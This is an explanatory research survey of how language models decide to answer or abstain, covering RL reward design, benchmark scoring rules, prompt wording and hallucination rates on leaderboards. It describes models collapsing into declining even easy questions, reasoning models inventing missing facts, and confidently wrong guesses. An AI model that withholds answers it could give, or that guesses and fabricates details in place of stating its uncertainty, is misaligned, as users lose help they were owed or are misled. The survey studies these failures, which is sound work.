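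A scoring rule can give the best policy the highest reward and still train a model toward a worse one. Suppose a model would get half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 20% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L = 3 points and declining earns 0, then answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2. The model should answer the easy questions and decline the rest. But if it cannot yet tell them apart and answers every question with the same probability a, its average reward is a(0.6 − 2.2)/2 = −0.8a. This is highest when a = 0, so training pushes the model to decline every question, including the easy ones.

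| Policy | Average reward at L = 3 |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −0.80 |
| Answer half of each kind | −0.40 |
| Answer 10% of each kind | −0.08 |
| Always abstain | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.30 |

Every reduction in a raises the reward, so training pushes the model towards always abstaining, while a graph of the reward shows steady improvement. The policy in the last row is better, but the model is less and less likely to discover it as it answers less often. At a = 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts at a question include an answer. When all eight attempts abstain, they all score 0, so there is no difference in reward for the model to learn from.

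*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this collapse mathematically. Training adjusts a through an underlying number v, with a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The effect of the reward on v is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The standard penalty pulls v back toward its original value v₀ with a force proportional to a(1 − a)(v₀ − v). Because this force contains the same factor a(1 − a), it also fades as the model stops answering, so it may not prevent the collapse.

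The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average and learning to decline hard questions also makes the model decline easy ones. At L = 1, answering everything in the example would earn +0.1, so the pressure to abstain disappears. Che and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why TruthRL has avoided runaway abstention.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions that met these conditions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of those questions right. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering easy questions within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000. The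 models had to choose between answering and abstaining in their first word, so the experiments do not cover models that abstain in their own words.

A common reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO adds another problem, because it divides the scores in each group of responses by their standard deviation. When one response out of eight is an answer and the others abstain, the answer ends up with a score of +√7 if it is correct and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. This makes the effective penalty 1 and the effective threshold 50%. At L = 3, a model that rarely answers would then learn to answer questions on which it has a 60% chance of being right, although the intended threshold is 75%.

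Che and colleagues propose requiring an answer and a confidence estimate c for every training question, and applying the threshold only in use. The reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes honest confidence the best choice. The weight α must exceed 1, because otherwise the model can gain by giving worse answers. Without the first term, a model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average even if it reports 30% honestly, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% loses nothing.

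With α = 2, coverage for the small model rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A separate linear probe supplied the confidence estimates, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to state them in words.

### Trained abstention compared with a separate selector

Two papers from October 2026 examine whether a model needs to learn to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at equal coverage, because a model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions.

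When two methods answer the same share of questions, one can make fewer errors by giving better answers or by declining more of the questions it would have got wrong. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure for a threshold on semantic entropy was 84.6%, so the threshold chose which questions to decline about as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

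This suggested a simpler approach, TAPS, which trains the model only for accuracy and then uses a separate confidence estimator to select which answers to withhold. The table gives average error rates among answered questions, with a probe on the model's internal activations as the estimator. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

| Coverage set by | Trained abstention | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe |
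|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its advantage over TruthRL was uneven. Against three versions of TruthRL, it had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. That average gain came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's error rate was 5 points lower, while on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher.

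The three TruthRL versions also show how hard it is to control trained abstention. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining, depending on the version. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct and r is the reward for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > r. The model should therefore answer only when p is above 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively, and coverage, the share of questions it answers, should fall considerably as r rises. In eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on the PopQA dataset, it rose from 38% to 46%. With TAPS, a user can change the threshold without retraining.

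Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, studied a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained four reinforcement-learning variants, three times each, to answer or abstain at a threshold given in the prompt. They also tuned a separate copy of the model, called a selector, to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. They compared these with the original model's P(True), calibrated on held-out questions.

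The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which did not appear in the reinforcement-learning prompts. At threshold t, a correct answer scored 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0. Dividing these scores by 1 − t gives the familiar 1, −L and 0. The table averages results over the two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | TriviaQA score per 100 questions | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error rate | NQ-Open score per 100 questions |
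|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where P(True) allowed only two answers out of 2,000. Differences between the reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive and changed direction between training runs.

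Terven and colleagues suggest that a model may have difficulty learning what the threshold means. Training compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group. If every response is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison stays the same. The model can learn the threshold's meaning only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

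Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions, while the selector trained on 2,000, so the study does not show that reinforcement learning is generally worse. But the selector also trained faster, taking about 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

The selector also transferred poorly. It was trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, and on NQ-Open it scored lower than always abstaining would have. Grading errors may explain part of the shortfall, since the automatic grader rejected some correct answers. After a partial human review, the score rose to about −0.4, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test whether TAPS transfers, because they trained the model and fitted the probe separately for each dataset.

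## How often models abstain, and what it costs in useful answers

Most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards and found that nine give "I don't know" essentially the same score as a wrong answer. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can fix reported software bugs, and scores a broken fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a guess may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

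Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions, also reports how well models are calibrated. But Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### The cost of a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA to measure how many useful answers are lost through abstention. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The prompts did not mention a scoring rule.

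Kalai and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its score at L = 1, and the difference between the two is the share of questions the model answered incorrectly. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.49 and a score of 0.05, so it answered about 44% of questions incorrectly. With the check, its accuracy was 0.42 and its score was 0.28, so it answered about 14% incorrectly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Check pays if L exceeds |
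|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.30 |

Per hundred questions, the check removes 7 of GPT-5's correct answers and 30 of its wrong ones. It therefore improves GPT-5's score when L, the penalty for a wrong answer as a fraction of the credit for a correct one, is above about 0.23. It improves the scores of all four models once the penalty is slightly more than half the credit for a correct answer. The loss of useful answers is still considerable, and Grok 4 loses more than a quarter of its correct answers. Accuracy falls for every model, so a developer who wants a high place on an accuracy leaderboard has a reason to leave the check out.

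### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. In their version, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. This creates the same incentives as the error penalty with threshold t. When t = 0, they instruct the model in the prompt to make its best guess.

A cautious model no longer loses points for its caution when the prompt states a rule about guessing. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions and answered fewer correctly than o4-mini. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. Guessing gave GPT-5-mini about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

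When the prompt included the rule, the consistency method improved the scores of all four leading models at every penalty, including L = 0. At L = 0, the method picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the gain there shows that a developer can use the technique without losing accuracy, but it is not evidence about abstention.

Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks about a medicine's dose expects the model to realize that an error could be serious, but an open rubric does not test whether it does. A benchmark could instead apply a suitable penalty to each question without stating the penalty, but its designers would have to decide how harmful each error is.

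### Whether models follow the rule

The four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which is worse than always abstaining.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the prompt's wording. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. All the prompts in the table's last three columns stated Kalai and colleagues' rule. Half of the prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

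| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line, and by 5.5 points without it.

A model could follow the rule and still abstain at the same rate at every threshold if it gave almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct. That might explain the second row, but not the first, where abstention fell as the threshold rose. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. These reversals affected up to 40% of questions for one model version, and 13.5% on average.

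Poor confidence estimates do not fully explain the failure. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still averaged only 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also changed their abstention rates by less than 5 points as the threshold rose, although two of them did much better when given the probability.

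The "I abstain" line also led models to withhold many useful answers. At t = 0.5, models with the line answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, for a score of about 5 points per hundred questions at L = 1. Moon compared this with a threshold applied outside the model, using P(True) scores recalibrated on labelled answers. With that threshold, models answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right, and scored about 18 points. But the labels came from the same set of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA, the score was worse than that of always abstaining.

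Moon then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in the training data, the model answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to more than 93%.

Commercial models can also fail to abstain more often when wrong answers carry a higher penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models error penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least about 99%. The models still answered almost every question, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

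Their stated confidence was still useful. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold rule to it after the models had answered. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models' scores improved but remained below zero. The confidence was badly calibrated on these hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

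Kalai and colleagues did see more abstention at higher thresholds. Their prompts stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues varied the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. The questions and most of the models also differed, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

### The cost of asking for "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured how many correct answers a prompt can lead a model to withhold. They let a model abstain, then required a best guess on every question it had declined. One prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Another, called I-CALM, asked for a confidence estimate, set payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

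The table converts Zong and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA into numbers per hundred questions. In the last row, the model answers only when its stated confidence meets a threshold, which they set so that it would answer as many questions as with I-CALM.

| Method | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Declined, would have been correct | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
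| No instruction | 97 | 45 | 52 | 0 | −6 | −110 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29 | 23 | 6 | 26 | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 56 | 36 | 20 | 9 | 16 | −24 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56 | 38 | 18 | 8 | 20 | −16 |

With the simple instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld more correct answers than it gave. Zong and colleagues consider this excessive and prefer I-CALM, which keeps about four fifths of the correct answers. But the two prompts score the same at L = 1, and only the simple instruction scores above zero at L = 3.

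I-CALM also did poorly under the payoffs it announced. With 0.4 points for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 0.7, but only about 65% of the model's answers were correct. Under those payoffs, I-CALM would score about 34 points per hundred questions, compared with 40 for always abstaining and about 45 for the simple instruction.

The simple instruction is unpredictable, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%.

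### Unanswerable questions

The questions in the experiments above all have known answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some rest on false premises or have no known answer. Others omit necessary information, such as a question that asks what dose of medicine to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. The paper's main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

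Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The researchers also measured precision to check for over-abstention, and found that most abstentions were justified.

Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average in two comparisons, each between a reasoning model and the model it was built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct final answers encourages this. If so, the training creates the same incentive to guess as accuracy benchmarks do. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention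 with little loss of precision.

The tested models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of a risk in reasoning training than of how current models behave.

### Current models

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's methodology, the test has 3,000 questions covering fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have abstained.

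| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), and the Claude figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). The effort settings have different names, but "high" is the highest available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

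The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. A model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h gives wrong answers to h(1 − a) of all questions. With 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, that is 20% of all questions. With 30% accuracy and a 25% rate, it is 17.5%. The second model's hallucination rate is half as high, but it makes almost as many errors because its accuracy is much lower.

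The firm also publishes a net score, which is the score at L = 1 per hundred questions. Since the net score divided by 100 equals a − h(1 − a), accuracy can be recovered as

a = (net score/100 + h)/(1 + h).

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is 54, so its accuracy is (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. Claude Opus 5.5's net score is 48, which gives an accuracy of about 65%. The table shows the results per hundred questions, counting partial answers as 0.

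| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Leading models have improved on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean that progress reversed.

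The test also counts toward the firm's widely followed ranking, the Intelligence Index. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination another 5%, so guessing can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. It earns 6 index points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, 8.5 in total. If it answered ten of the questions it had abstained on and got six right, its accuracy would rise to 66%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 71% and its total would fall to about 8.1.
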